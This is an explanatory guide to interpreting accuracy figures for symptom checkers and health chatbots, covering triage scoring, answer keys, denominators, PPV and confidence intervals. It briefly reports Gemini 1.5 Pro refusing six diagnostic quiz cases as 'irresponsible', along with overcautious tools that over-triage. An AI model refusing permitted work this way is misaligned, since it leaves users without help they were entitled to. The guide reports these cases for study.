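# How to judge accuracy claims for AI symptom checkers and diagnostic apps

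## Symptom checkers, diagnostic apps and how their accuracy is measured

A symptom checker is an app, website or chatbot in which a layperson enters symptoms and gets possible diagnoses, advice on where to seek care, or both. Vendors often advertise these tools with an accuracy figure, usually a single percentage. That figure comes from a small experiment and means little unless the reader knows how the experiment was done.

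The oldest products work as questionnaires. The user picks a complaint, answers mostly multiple-choice questions, and receives a list of illnesses or a recommendation. A typical example is *Symptom Checker* from Novant Health, an American health system, which takes two to four minutes to complete and then directs the user to self-care, a doctor's visit or urgent care. By 2015 medical schools, hospitals, insurers and government agencies hosted such tools, according to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015), a release from Harvard Medical School.

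Chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary prose, have no fixed questionnaire. The user writes whatever seems relevant and the model replies, sometimes with questions. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in its chatbot where early users could link medical records and upload photos. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A reworked version, Health in ChatGPT, began rolling out to American adults on July 23. At that point, health conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A lawsuit filed in a California court on July 22 sought to halt the product until independent auditors could verify its safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches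 Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI grades these models with HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics that physicians wrote. A HealthBench score therefore doesn't measure how often a model's diagnoses or its advice on where to seek care are correct, and it isn't comparable with the percentages that other vendors publish.

Some apps analyze photographs. A skin scanner takes a picture of a mole and returns a risk rating or a list of skin conditions. General chatbots now accept photos too, so the product categories overlap and comparison is harder. Kopka and Feufel (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that two tools may assess the same case differently because one accepts free text or images and the other accepts only ticked boxes.

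### Diagnosis and triage

A diagnosis names the illness, while triage tells the user where to seek care and how soon. Most research on symptom checkers uses three triage levels: emergency care, typically for a case such as a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung); a non-emergency doctor's visit, for a middle-ear infection; and self-care, for a common cold. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the case requires, such as telling someone with a pulmonary embolism to book an appointment for next week. Over-triage is the reverse, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department.

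For someone using a symptom checker at home, triage advice often matters more than the diagnosis. Ateev Mehrotra, senior author of the 2015 study behind the Harvard release, gave the example of a patient with fever, headache, stiff neck and confusion. Whether the cause is meningitis or encephalitis matters much less to that patient than getting to an emergency room quickly. A tool that confuses the two illnesses can still give the right advice, and tools commonly name the right illness but give the wrong advice. An advertised "accuracy" therefore can't be interpreted unless it specifies diagnosis or triage.

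### From a written case to a percentage

Most published accuracy figures come from vignettes, which are short written patient cases with agreed answers, used to test an app in place of real patients. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* reports how an early ChatGPT (mostly the December 15 version) performed on 45 vignettes that the research group had assembled years before. One describes a 12-year-old girl with sudden, severe abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, diarrhea and a temperature of 104°F, whose abdomen is tense and guarded on examination. The paper includes every case and reply, so a reader can follow the girl's case through to its score.

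The first step is to choose the cases and decide which answer to treat as correct for each. That answer, together with the procedure that produced it, is the reference standard. Here the answer is appendicitis for the diagnosis and emergency care for the triage. This step can go wrong if the cases are tidier than the complaints people bring to an app, or if doctors would disagree about the reference answer. The group acknowledges the second problem in its own urgency categories, which it calls subjective.

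Next, a person enters the case into the app. The original is in clinical language, and a parent at home would not report "guarding", meaning a tense abdomen. The researchers rewrote it in a parent's voice, describing a daughter who won't let anyone touch her belly. They also removed test results, including the electrocardiogram in the heart attack vignette, which nearly gives away the diagnosis. The person typing may add or drop information. When an app asks something the vignette doesn't cover, Kopka and Feufel note, clinicians tend to fill the gap from experience, while laypeople guess or ignore the question.

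ChatGPT first suggested a gastrointestinal infection, such as food poisoning, then an inflammatory condition, such as appendicitis. Different wording or another version of the model could have changed the answer. The group found that "What's wrong with me" and "What is most likely causing my symptoms" produced different output.

Whether the app's reply counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the app's first k suggestions. The app listed appendicitis second, so its reply would be a miss under a top-1 rule, but the researchers used top-3 and marked it correct.

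Scoring the triage advice took more work. ChatGPT at first advised taking the girl to a healthcare provider as soon as possible, which might mean a clinic the next morning. The researchers then asked how quickly she needed care, and then whether to take her to the emergency department. ChatGPT replied that the emergency department may be best if the symptoms are severe, but only when asked this last question. The researchers scored this as correct because the pain in the vignette is severe. This reading is defensible, but a frightened parent might not have asked the third question, which itself names the right answer. In another emergency vignette, about a four-year-old with bloody diarrhea, the researchers accepted advice to contact the pediatrician or visit an urgent care center or emergency room, which a stricter scorer would have marked wrong.

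When the question has a yes-or-no answer, researchers usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For example, if a skin scanner examines 100 moles, 10 of them melanomas, and flags 9 of the 10, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 72 of the 90 harmless moles, its specificity is 80%. The scanner has then flagged 27 moles, of which 9, or one in three, are melanomas. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common melanoma is among the people scanned. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is much use to a buyer alone, because a scanner that flagged every mole would have a sensitivity of 100% and still be worthless.

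The last step in calculating accuracy is to divide the number of correct results by the number of cases, and the figure depends on which cases are counted. Suppose an app answers 36 of 45 test cases, gets 27 right, and returns nothing usable for the other nine, perhaps because it covers only adults. Its accuracy is 75% of the cases it answered or 60% of all the cases in the test. Both figures are calculated correctly, but a vendor has a reason to advertise the higher one.

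### The 2015 study that set the pattern

The 45 vignettes come from the first large independent test of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which covered 23 free English-language tools. The researchers drew 15 emergencies, 15 non-emergencies and 15 self-care cases from textbooks and other medical sources. Two physicians rated each case independently and discussed their disagreements to settle the correct triage answer. One person with no other role in the study typed the cases into the tools. Comstock, in *Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, counted 11 tools that offered both diagnosis and triage, eight that offered only diagnosis and four that offered only triage.

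The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations, within the first three in 51%, and within the first 20 in 58%. Extending the list from three suggestions to 20 therefore added only seven points, and the correct diagnosis was still missing in about four evaluations out of ten. Physicians given the same vignettes in a 2016 study listed the correct diagnosis first about 72% of the time.

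Triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations, but accuracy was lower for less urgent cases. The tools gave appropriate advice in 80% of emergency evaluations, 55% of non-emergency ones and 33% of self-care ones. Because emergency care is the highest triage level and self-care the lowest, these figures mean that the tools recommended too little care in about one in five emergency evaluations (under-triage) and unnecessary professional care in about two in three self-care evaluations (over-triage). Semigran and colleagues called the advice generally risk averse.

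According to the Harvard release, tools scoring 57% were roughly equal to the telephone triage lines that primary care practices used at the time. They were better than a plain web search, which in other studies had led to content suggesting emergency treatment for only 64% of urgent symptoms. But the 57% also depends on the mix of cases in the test. The plain average of the three rates, 80%, 55% and 33%, is 56%, so the overall score is close to what equal numbers of each type of case would produce. The same tools would have scored lower on a set with more colds in it.

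Triage accuracy ranged from 33% to 78% across the tools. The 45 cases were split equally among three levels of urgency, so a tool that always recommends emergency care would score exactly 33%. One of the tools, iTriage, did recommend emergency care every time. It had perfect sensitivity for emergencies, but its advice could not help users tell whether their case was an emergency.

The published percentages leave out some of the possible pairings of tool and case. The 15 tools that gave triage advice could each be tested on 45 cases, making 675 pairings, but the triage percentage is based on 532. For diagnosis, 19 tools make 855 possible pairings, of which 770 were counted. All of these evaluations use the same 45 cases.

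The study also found that the tools with the most accurate diagnoses (Isabel, iTriage, Mayo Clinic and Symcat) were not those with the best triage advice (Healthychildren.org, Steps2Care and Symptify). A later reanalysis of the 2015 data examined the 151 evaluations in which a tool that offered both diagnosis and triage had listed the correct diagnosis first. In 57 of them (38%), the triage advice was wrong, nearly always because it was too cautious.

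According to Kopka and Feufel, most later studies kept the procedure, sometimes with more vignettes or an extra triage level. For example, in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021) had a non-clinical researcher run 50 vignettes through each system. In Kopka and Feufel's view, the approach lacked any kind of quality control.

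### The same cases five years later

Schmieding and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2015 experiment in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, using the same 45 vignettes and reference answers. Between June and December 2020, a research assistant without clinical training entered the cases into 22 apps that gave triage advice. The median app gave correct triage advice for 55.8% of the cases it could handle, a small change from 59.1% in 2015.

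The breakdown by urgency looks very different.

| Urgency of the case | 2015, all triage tools (Semigran and colleagues) | 2015, the 11 tools able to advise self-care (Schmieding and colleagues) | 2020, the 17 apps able to advise self-care (Schmieding and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80% | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency | 55% | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care | 33% | 46% | 46% |

The first two columns of figures describe the same experiment. Leaving out the tools that never recommend self-care raises the self-care result from 33% to 46% even though no tool has changed, which is another effect of changing the denominator. The last two columns show a real change in performance, with the 2020 apps recognizing far fewer emergencies and doing better on the middle group. The tools made 2.8 over-triage errors for each under-triage error in 2015, but nearly equal numbers of each in 2020.

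Overall accuracy can hide a decline in how well symptom checkers recognize emergencies. When Schmieding and colleagues reduced the task to one question, emergency or not, median accuracy was 78.6% in 2015 and 80% in 2020, which a vendor could truthfully have reported as a slight improvement. Over the same period, median sensitivity fell from 85.7% to 51.9%, while median specificity rose from 82.1% to 93.3%. Two thirds of the vignettes are not emergencies, so a modest gain on those offset a much larger loss on the rest.

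Schmieding and colleagues also compared the apps with laypeople who had judged the same cases without one. The median layperson spotted 73.3% of the emergencies and correctly judged 90% of the other cases not to be emergencies. Only four of the 22 apps (Mayo, Ada, Isabel and Healthwise) beat the median layperson on all three of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in identifying emergencies. Five others did so in deciding whether professional care was needed at all, and no app did so on both tasks.

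Diagnosis seemed to improve. The median app listed the correct illness first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%, and six of the seven apps tested in both studies improved. But the vignettes had been public since 2015, so some of the gain could have come from developers training their apps on them.

The evidence that emergency recognition fell has weaknesses. Only eight of the 15 triage tools from 2015 were still available, so the comparison is largely between different products, and one non-native English speaker entered all the data. Still, an Australian study from 2020, which used a partly different set of cases, found a median sensitivity for emergencies of 61.5%, so data entry alone is less likely to explain the fall.

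Neither study included a chatbot built on a large language model, and their percentages are out of date for current products, but their method has lasted. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, published in 2025, cites a review that compared symptom checkers, language models and laypeople. The review found moderate average triage accuracy for all three, with the most variation among symptom checkers.

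### Who relies on these tools in 2026

Far more people now ask AI about their health than once looked for a symptom checker by name. In the past year, 32% of American adults turned to AI chatbots for health information, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Most wanted quick advice, but some, especially younger adults, did so partly because they had trouble affording or reaching care. Use has grown most among people aged 45 and older and first-time users, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*. OpenAI counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. Some of them want a diagnosis, whatever the product's stated purpose. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists self-diagnosis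 among the reasons people give and reports that nearly all users find the information helpful.

With that many users, a wrong accuracy figure does harm whichever way it misleads. If it hides under-triage, people with emergencies stay at home. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from getting treatment for a pulmonary embolism and that he nearly died as a result. Semigran and colleagues gave the same condition as their example of an emergency.

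If the accuracy figure hides over-triage, the harm is spread across more people and rarely reaches a court. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, cite an estimate that 12% of emergency department visits should have been handled elsewhere. An overcautious app adds to these visits, often making other patients wait longer for care they need.

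## What counts as a correct answer

An accuracy figure depends on the scoring rules as well as on the app. Different rules can produce different, correctly calculated percentages from the same answers to the same cases, and advertisers rarely state which rule they used.

### Scoring a list of diagnoses

Most apps return a list of possible illnesses, so the tester has to decide how far down the list to look. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, published in 2024, reports results for three older chatbots on 324 quiz cases. GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first (top-1) in 41.0% of cases and among its first three (top-3) in 49.4%. Claude 3 Opus scored 54.0% and 62.0%. Counting the first three diagnoses instead of only the first raised both models' scores by about eight points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's top-3 score was 41.0%, the same as GPT-4o's top-1 score. Comparing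 those two figures would make the models look equal, although GPT-4o scored seven or eight points higher when both were judged by the same rule.

The choice of rule can also decide whether an app looks as good as a doctor. In *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020) tested eight apps and seven general practitioners (GPs) on 200 vignettes. The study came from Ada Health, which makes one of the apps. Every GP beat every app on top-1 accuracy, but Ada was statistically indistinguishable from several of the GPs on top-3 and top-5 accuracy. A top-k score cannot fall as k grows and does not penalize wrong suggestions, so the researchers also calculated "relevance", the share of an app's suggestions that matched any accepted diagnosis.

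Someone then has to decide whether each suggestion matches the reference answer. If the reference answer is gastroenteritis and the app suggests food poisoning, a strict scorer would mark it wrong, while a lenient one would mark it correct. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, a panel of physicians judged every suggestion that wasn't word-for-word identical to the reference answer, without knowing which app or GP it came from.

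El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, tested a single app, Healthily, on 139 vignettes, each with a ranked list of three accepted diagnoses. The paper's tables cover 556 consultations. Healthily's first suggestion was the top-ranked diagnosis in 26.1% of them and one of the three accepted diagnoses in 37.4%. In about a quarter of the consultations, Healthily suggested no illness at all, and leaving those out raises the two figures to 34.9% and 50.1%. Healthily's diagnostic accuracy therefore ranged from 26% to 50%, depending on which diagnoses counted as correct and whether consultations with no suggested illness were included.

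### Scoring triage advice

For triage, the score depends first on the number of levels. Suppose the reference answer for an earache is a doctor's visit this week and the app recommends one today. The app is right under the usual three levels, but wrong if there is a fourth level for care within a day. Kopka and Feufel recommend using three levels and counting "within a day" as non-emergency, then repeating the calculation with that category counted as an emergency, or as its own level, to see whether the result changes.

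*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on the number of triage levels. It tested six chatbots on 50 vignettes in Chinese, half of them emergencies. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 93.3% of the emergencies and never sent a non-emergency case to the emergency department, which works out at 96.7% accuracy on two levels, emergency and non-emergency. When clinic visits and home observation counted as separate levels, its accuracy was 80.7%, the lowest of the six. The chatbots could tell emergencies from other cases, but several had trouble telling cases that needed a clinic visit from those suited to home observation. Depending on the model, they recognized between 51.5% and 87.9% of the home observation cases.

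Some researchers accept a range of answers, since doctors may differ over whether a cough needs attention today or tomorrow. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026 and used five levels of urgency. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level for 77.3% of questions and gave an acceptable level for 88.7%. The figures were 70.7% and 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 63.3% and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. The researchers set the acceptable range for each question before any model answered, so a scorer could not widen it to fit the replies.

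"Safe" is a looser standard than "correct", and its definition varies. Ceney and colleagues rated the same triage advice 57.7% correct and 82.6% safe. El-Osta and colleagues called advice safe if it was at least as urgent as the reference answer. Gilbert and colleagues used six levels of urgency and also accepted advice one level too low. An app that told everyone to call an ambulance would score 100% for safety under either definition. Under Gilbert and colleagues' rule, telling a patient who needs an emergency department to see a primary care doctor within four hours counts as safe. Ada's safety score of 97.0%, equal to the GPs' average, includes any such advice.

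### Cases the app did not answer

The more cases an app declines, the more the choice of denominator matters. If it declines 100 of 200 cases and gets 60 of the rest right, its maker can report 60% accuracy on the cases it answered or 30% on all 200.

In the test by Gilbert and colleagues, Babylon's accuracy depended heavily on whether unanswered vignettes were counted. Babylon, a British app, suggested conditions for only 51.5% of the 200 vignettes. Its top-3 accuracy was 32.0% across all 200, which ranked it sixth of the eight apps. Counting only the vignettes it answered raises its accuracy to about 62% and its rank to second. Ada answered 99%, so its accuracy changes by less than a percentage point. The apps declined cases because the patient was pregnant or too young, the symptoms were too severe, or the app didn't recognize the complaint or didn't cover mental health.

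Gilbert and colleagues considered the all-cases figure more relevant to someone choosing an app. It is the better default because users don't know beforehand whether the app will decline their case. But an app sold only to adults shouldn't lose marks for declining to diagnose toddlers. The fair solution is to publish both figures along with the share of cases answered. Chatbots also decline cases, though less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused six of the 324 quiz cases on the grounds that a differential diagnosis would be irresponsible, and the researchers who tested it counted those refusals as wrong answers.

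### An app that always gives the same advice

An app that gives everyone the same advice, as iTriage did in 2015, scores 33% on a test set split equally among the three levels of urgency. On a set where 70% of the cases need a doctor's visit, an app that always recommends one scores 70%. That app never tells someone who needs care to stay home, but it tells every heart attack patient to make an appointment instead of getting emergency care.

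The 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* describes a system that advised a doctor's visit in 85% of cases, even when self-care was appropriate.

It is therefore useful to compare any accuracy figure with the best score an app could have got by giving the same answer in every case. Cai and colleagues did this for their urology vignettes, where "always go to the emergency department" would have scored 50%. El-Osta and colleagues did not, but the score can be calculated from their counts. In the final version of their answer key, a doctor's visit was the correct advice in 348 of the 556 consultations, so "always see a GP" would have scored 62.6%, slightly more than Healthily's 61.9%. That makes 61.9% nearly worthless as a description of Healthily, but the app isn't useless. It correctly sent about three quarters of the urgent cases to urgent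 care, while "always see a GP" would have sent none.

### How often an alarm is right

When an app warns of a particular condition, the user wants to know how likely the warning is to be right. That likelihood, the positive predictive value (PPV), follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of users who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

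The fraction is the share of users the app flags correctly divided by the share it flags, correctly or not.

An app might have a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each for a condition that 1% of its users have. Out of 10,000 users, 100 have the condition, and the app flags 97 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 users without the condition, which is 297 people. Of the 394 users flagged, only 97, or about 25%, have the condition. The vendor could still advertise 97% accuracy because the app gave the right result for 9,700 of the 10,000 users, though an app that never flagged anyone would have been right for 9,900.

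With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV rises to 78% if 10% of users have the condition and to 97% if half do. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of serious cases than an app's real users have, so alarms look more reliable in the test than they are at home. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, from October 2025, used 51 vignettes, of which 14 were emergencies. It reports that Ada had a sensitivity of 92.9% for emergencies and a specificity of 90.5%. With that mix of cases, about 79% of Ada's emergency alarms would be right. If only 1% of users had an emergency, about 9% of the alarms would be right.

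A low PPV can be acceptable. Ten trips to the emergency department for each real heart attack may be reasonable, but ten biopsies for each harmless growth would not be.

### Who decides the right answer

All of these measures depend on the answer key being correct. The key comes from one physician, a panel, a guideline or a confirmed diagnosis, and each source has its own weakness.

Using one physician's judgment as the correct answer is cheap, but it makes an app's score depend on that physician's habits. El-Osta and colleagues asked three GPs to sort the same 139 vignettes by urgency. One sent 83 of them to urgent care, while the other two sent 38 and 45. An app that agreed with the other two would appear to under-triage dozens of cases if it were scored against the first GP alone.

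A panel usually settles such differences by majority vote or discussion, but the finished key doesn't show which answers the panelists disagreed on. Xiao and colleagues dropped any question for which their panel couldn't agree on a stable answer. This makes the key more reliable, but it probably also raises the scores, because it removes the ambiguous cases, where good advice is hardest to give.

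Guidelines are public, so anyone can check an answer against them. Ceney and colleagues compared triage advice with national guidelines. But guidelines don't cover everything, and Xiao's panel used its own judgment where a guideline was incomplete or didn't fit the five levels of urgency.

A confirmed diagnosis is the strongest standard for naming an illness. But Gilbert and colleagues point out that it often rests on an examination, scan or blood test that the app never had. Schmieding and colleagues add that when symptoms first appear, which is when people tend to use these apps, a case may have more than one right answer. For triage, a confirmed diagnosis can mislead, because someone with crushing chest pain that turns out to be indigestion was still right to go to the emergency department.

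El-Osta and colleagues set out to measure how much the answer key can vary. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for British family doctors, wrote the vignettes. Its doctors started each one with a condition in mind and based the triage answer on the most likely diagnosis. The three independent GPs saw only the text and based their answers on the most severe diagnosis they considered possible. If the possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, are indigestion, inflamed rib cartilage and a heart attack, the first rule leads to self-care or a routine visit and the second to urgent care.

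The answer keys differed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and only 0.24 for primary care. The GPs' first diagnosis matched the RCGP's in 52% to 58% of vignettes, a figure that an app would advertise as its top-1 accuracy. The RCGP's diagnosis was somewhere on the GPs' lists in about 80%.

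The researchers then merged the two keys and rescored the same Healthily replies. The share of correct first suggestions rose from 37.4% to 41.2%, and triage accuracy rose from 43.3% to 61.9%. The new key can't explain all of the gain in triage accuracy. The paper lists 127 consultations with no triage advice in the comparison with the RCGP's key, but only 14 in the comparison with the merged key. Whether an app gave advice can't depend on the answer key, so the paper must have treated missing advice differently in the two comparisons. Without the missing cases, triage accuracy rises from 56.2% to 63.5%, a gain of seven points instead of nearly 19. The disagreement among the doctors is solid evidence that the key matters, unlike the size of the triage gain.

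Healthily matched the RCGP's own answers 43% of the time and the merged key 62% of the time. But Stewart's press release for Imperial College London, *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, reported that Healthily matched the RCGP's recommendations 62% of the time.

### Agreement with a doctor

Many accuracy figures are rates of agreement. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, published in February 2026, compares nurses and two chatbots with physicians in rating how urgently children needed care. A rating counted as correct if it matched the physician's. By this measure, the nurses were correct for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. These figures don't show that ChatGPT outperformed the nurses, because a nurse whose rating differed after noticing something the physician missed would be marked wrong,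 while ChatGPT would be marked correct for making the same mistake as the physician.

Agreement with doctors is still worth measuring, because a tool that constantly contradicts them is probably wrong much of the time. But when the tool and the doctors differ, researchers need to know what happened to the patients to find out who was right. The 99.2% figure that the telehealth company Doctronic advertises is also a rate of agreement with clinicians.

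### Two headlines from one dataset

In April 2026, one paper led to two very different claims about chatbots. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, said the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time, it said, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms. Newspapers preferred the second figure, and Rai (2026), in *Relying on AI for health advice?*, told readers that chatbots had misdiagnosed over 80% of early cases.

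*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all of which have since been succeeded by stronger ones. Each case unfolded in stages, from the first symptoms and possible illnesses through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage the model answered "select all that apply" questions, and a medical student compared its answers with the manual's key.

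A model got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The researchers defined the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. Suppose the key for a patient with chest pain lists five possible illnesses. A model that names only four of them fails, even if one of the four is the illness the patient turns out to have. A model also fails if it names all five and adds a sixth that isn't in the key.

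Under this strict rule, all the models failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis and less than 40% of the time on the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers also calculated ordinary accuracy, which gave credit for partly correct answers, and the models scored between 81% and 90% overall. According to the medical website Peter Attia MD, their accuracy was around 75% on the differential diagnosis and about 85% to 95% on final diagnosis and treatment.

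A model can have an accuracy of 75% and a failure rate above 80% on the same questions, depending on how answers are scored. If a question requires six separate judgments and the model gets each one right 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18) and fails 82% of such questions. A final diagnosis is usually a single illness, so there are fewer chances for error.

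The models did worse on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis by either measure, but the strict rule makes the gap look larger. In the researchers' own statistical model, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on the differential, while the failure rates differ by more than 40 points. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how often a physician would reproduce the manual's list exactly, though the experience of El-Osta's GPs suggests not very often. The failure rate also doesn't measure how often the true illness was missing from the list, which is what a patient would most want to know.

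Rao and colleagues also introduced a score called PrIME-LLM, which gives a third set of numbers for the same replies. They plot a model's accuracy in five categories on a five-sided chart, and the score is the area covered as a share of the maximum. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The score is meant to penalize a model that is strong in one category and weak in another, but it also lowers the numbers for balanced models. Because area grows with the square of length, a model with 90% accuracy in every category would score only 0.81. The models ranked in almost the same order as they did by plain accuracy.

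### Measures that belong together

A single percentage is not enough to describe how well a triage tool performs. Kopka and Feufel ask researchers to report overall accuracy, accuracy at each level of urgency, the safety of the advice, the tendency to over-triage and the share of cases the tool answers. *symptomcheckR*, a free software package from 2024, calculates these measures.

El-Osta and colleagues published counts detailed enough to work these out for Healthily and for an imaginary app that sends everyone to a GP. Both columns use the merged answer key and all 556 consultations. "Safe" means advice at least as urgent as the key requires.

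| Measure | Healthily | Always "see a GP" |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy, self-care cases | 30.6% | 0% |
| Accuracy, primary care cases | 62.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy, urgent cases | 75.7% | 0% |
| Safe advice | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Over-triage, as a share of wrong advice | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| Cases answered | 97.5% | 100% |

The first row doesn't distinguish the two, but the other rows do. Most of Healthily's errors are overcautious, and it handles urgent cases far better than mild ones. The last row depends on the count of missing advice. With the 127 missing replies listed elsewhere in the paper, the share answered would be 77.2%.

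Some developers now leave out the overall figure. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, from August 2026, uses three error rates as its main results: urgent cases given too low a level of care, non-urgent cases told to manage at home, and milder cases given too high a level of care. Each rate has its own denominator, so they can't simply be added. El-Osta and colleagues added such rates when they reported that 28.6% of Healthily's advice was unsafe, the sum of 4.3% of the primary care cases and 24.3% of the urgent ones. The actual count was 48 unsafe recommendations in 556 consultations, or 8.6%.

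## How many cases stand behind the percentage

Even under a fair scoring rule, any score depends partly on luck. An app that gets 15 of 45 test cases right scores 33%, but on another 45 cases of the same kind it might get 12 or 19 right. The fewer the cases, the more the score depends on which ones happened to be in the test.

### The range around a score

A confidence interval measures this luck by showing the range of true values compatible with the result, given the number of independent cases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way and calculated the usual 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

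For a share of correct answers, a good choice is the Wilson interval. It needs only the observed share (p) and the number of cases (n):

(p + z²/2n ± z × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 15 correct answers out of 45, p is 0.333 and z²/2n is 0.043, which add up to 0.376. The part after the ± sign is 0.144, and the divisor is 1.085. The lower limit is (0.376 − 0.144) ÷ 1.085, or 21%, and the upper limit is (0.376 + 0.144) ÷ 1.085, or 48%. The app's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to nearly one in two.

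Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], which gives 20% to 47% here. The two formulas give noticeably different results near 0% and 100%. If an app gets 15 out of 15 right, p(1 − p) is zero and the simple interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as if 15 cases had proved the app perfect. The Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked formulas for confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it was less reliable on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent.

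The table shows the Wilson interval for an app that scores 80% on tests of different sizes.

| Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 55% to 93% |
| 36 of 45 | 66% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. In a 45-case test, each case counts for 2.2 percentage points, so an advertised "82.2%" means 37 correct answers, and the decimal adds no precision.

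The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which test cases were selected, and it assumes they were drawn at random from a much larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, makes this assumption explicit. Researchers write vignettes or pick them from textbooks rather than drawing them at random, so the uncertainty about how an app will perform for its users is larger than the interval.

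### No missed emergencies

Suppose a vendor reports that its app missed none of the emergencies in a test that contained 15, as the 2015 set did. An app with a true miss rate of 18% would still catch all 15 about one time in 20 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A perfect result on 15 emergencies therefore can't rule out a true miss rate of nearly one in five.

The rule of three gives this limit without a calculator. If nothing went wrong in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. With 15 cases it gives 20%, which is slightly too high but close enough.

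The same rule also gives the number of cases a test needs. To show that an app misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a tester needs about 300 emergencies with no misses, or about 475 with one miss. If a third of the cases are emergencies, as in the 2015 test set, 300 emergencies would require 900 vignettes. Very few published tests of symptom checkers come near that, so a claim that an app "never misses" an emergency nearly always goes beyond its evidence.

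### Two apps on the same 45 cases

Suppose two apps are tested on the same 45 cases, and app A gets 30 right (67%) while app B gets 24 (53%). If the apps had faced different cases, the 95% interval for the 13-point difference would run from about 7 points in B's favor to 33 points in A's, too wide to show which app was better. Using the same cases allows a more precise comparison because the same cases tend to be hard or easy for both apps. Only the cases where one app was right and the other wrong help show which app is better.

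The same two scores can hide very different patterns:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 24 | 16 |
| Only A right | 6 | 14 |
| Only B right | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |

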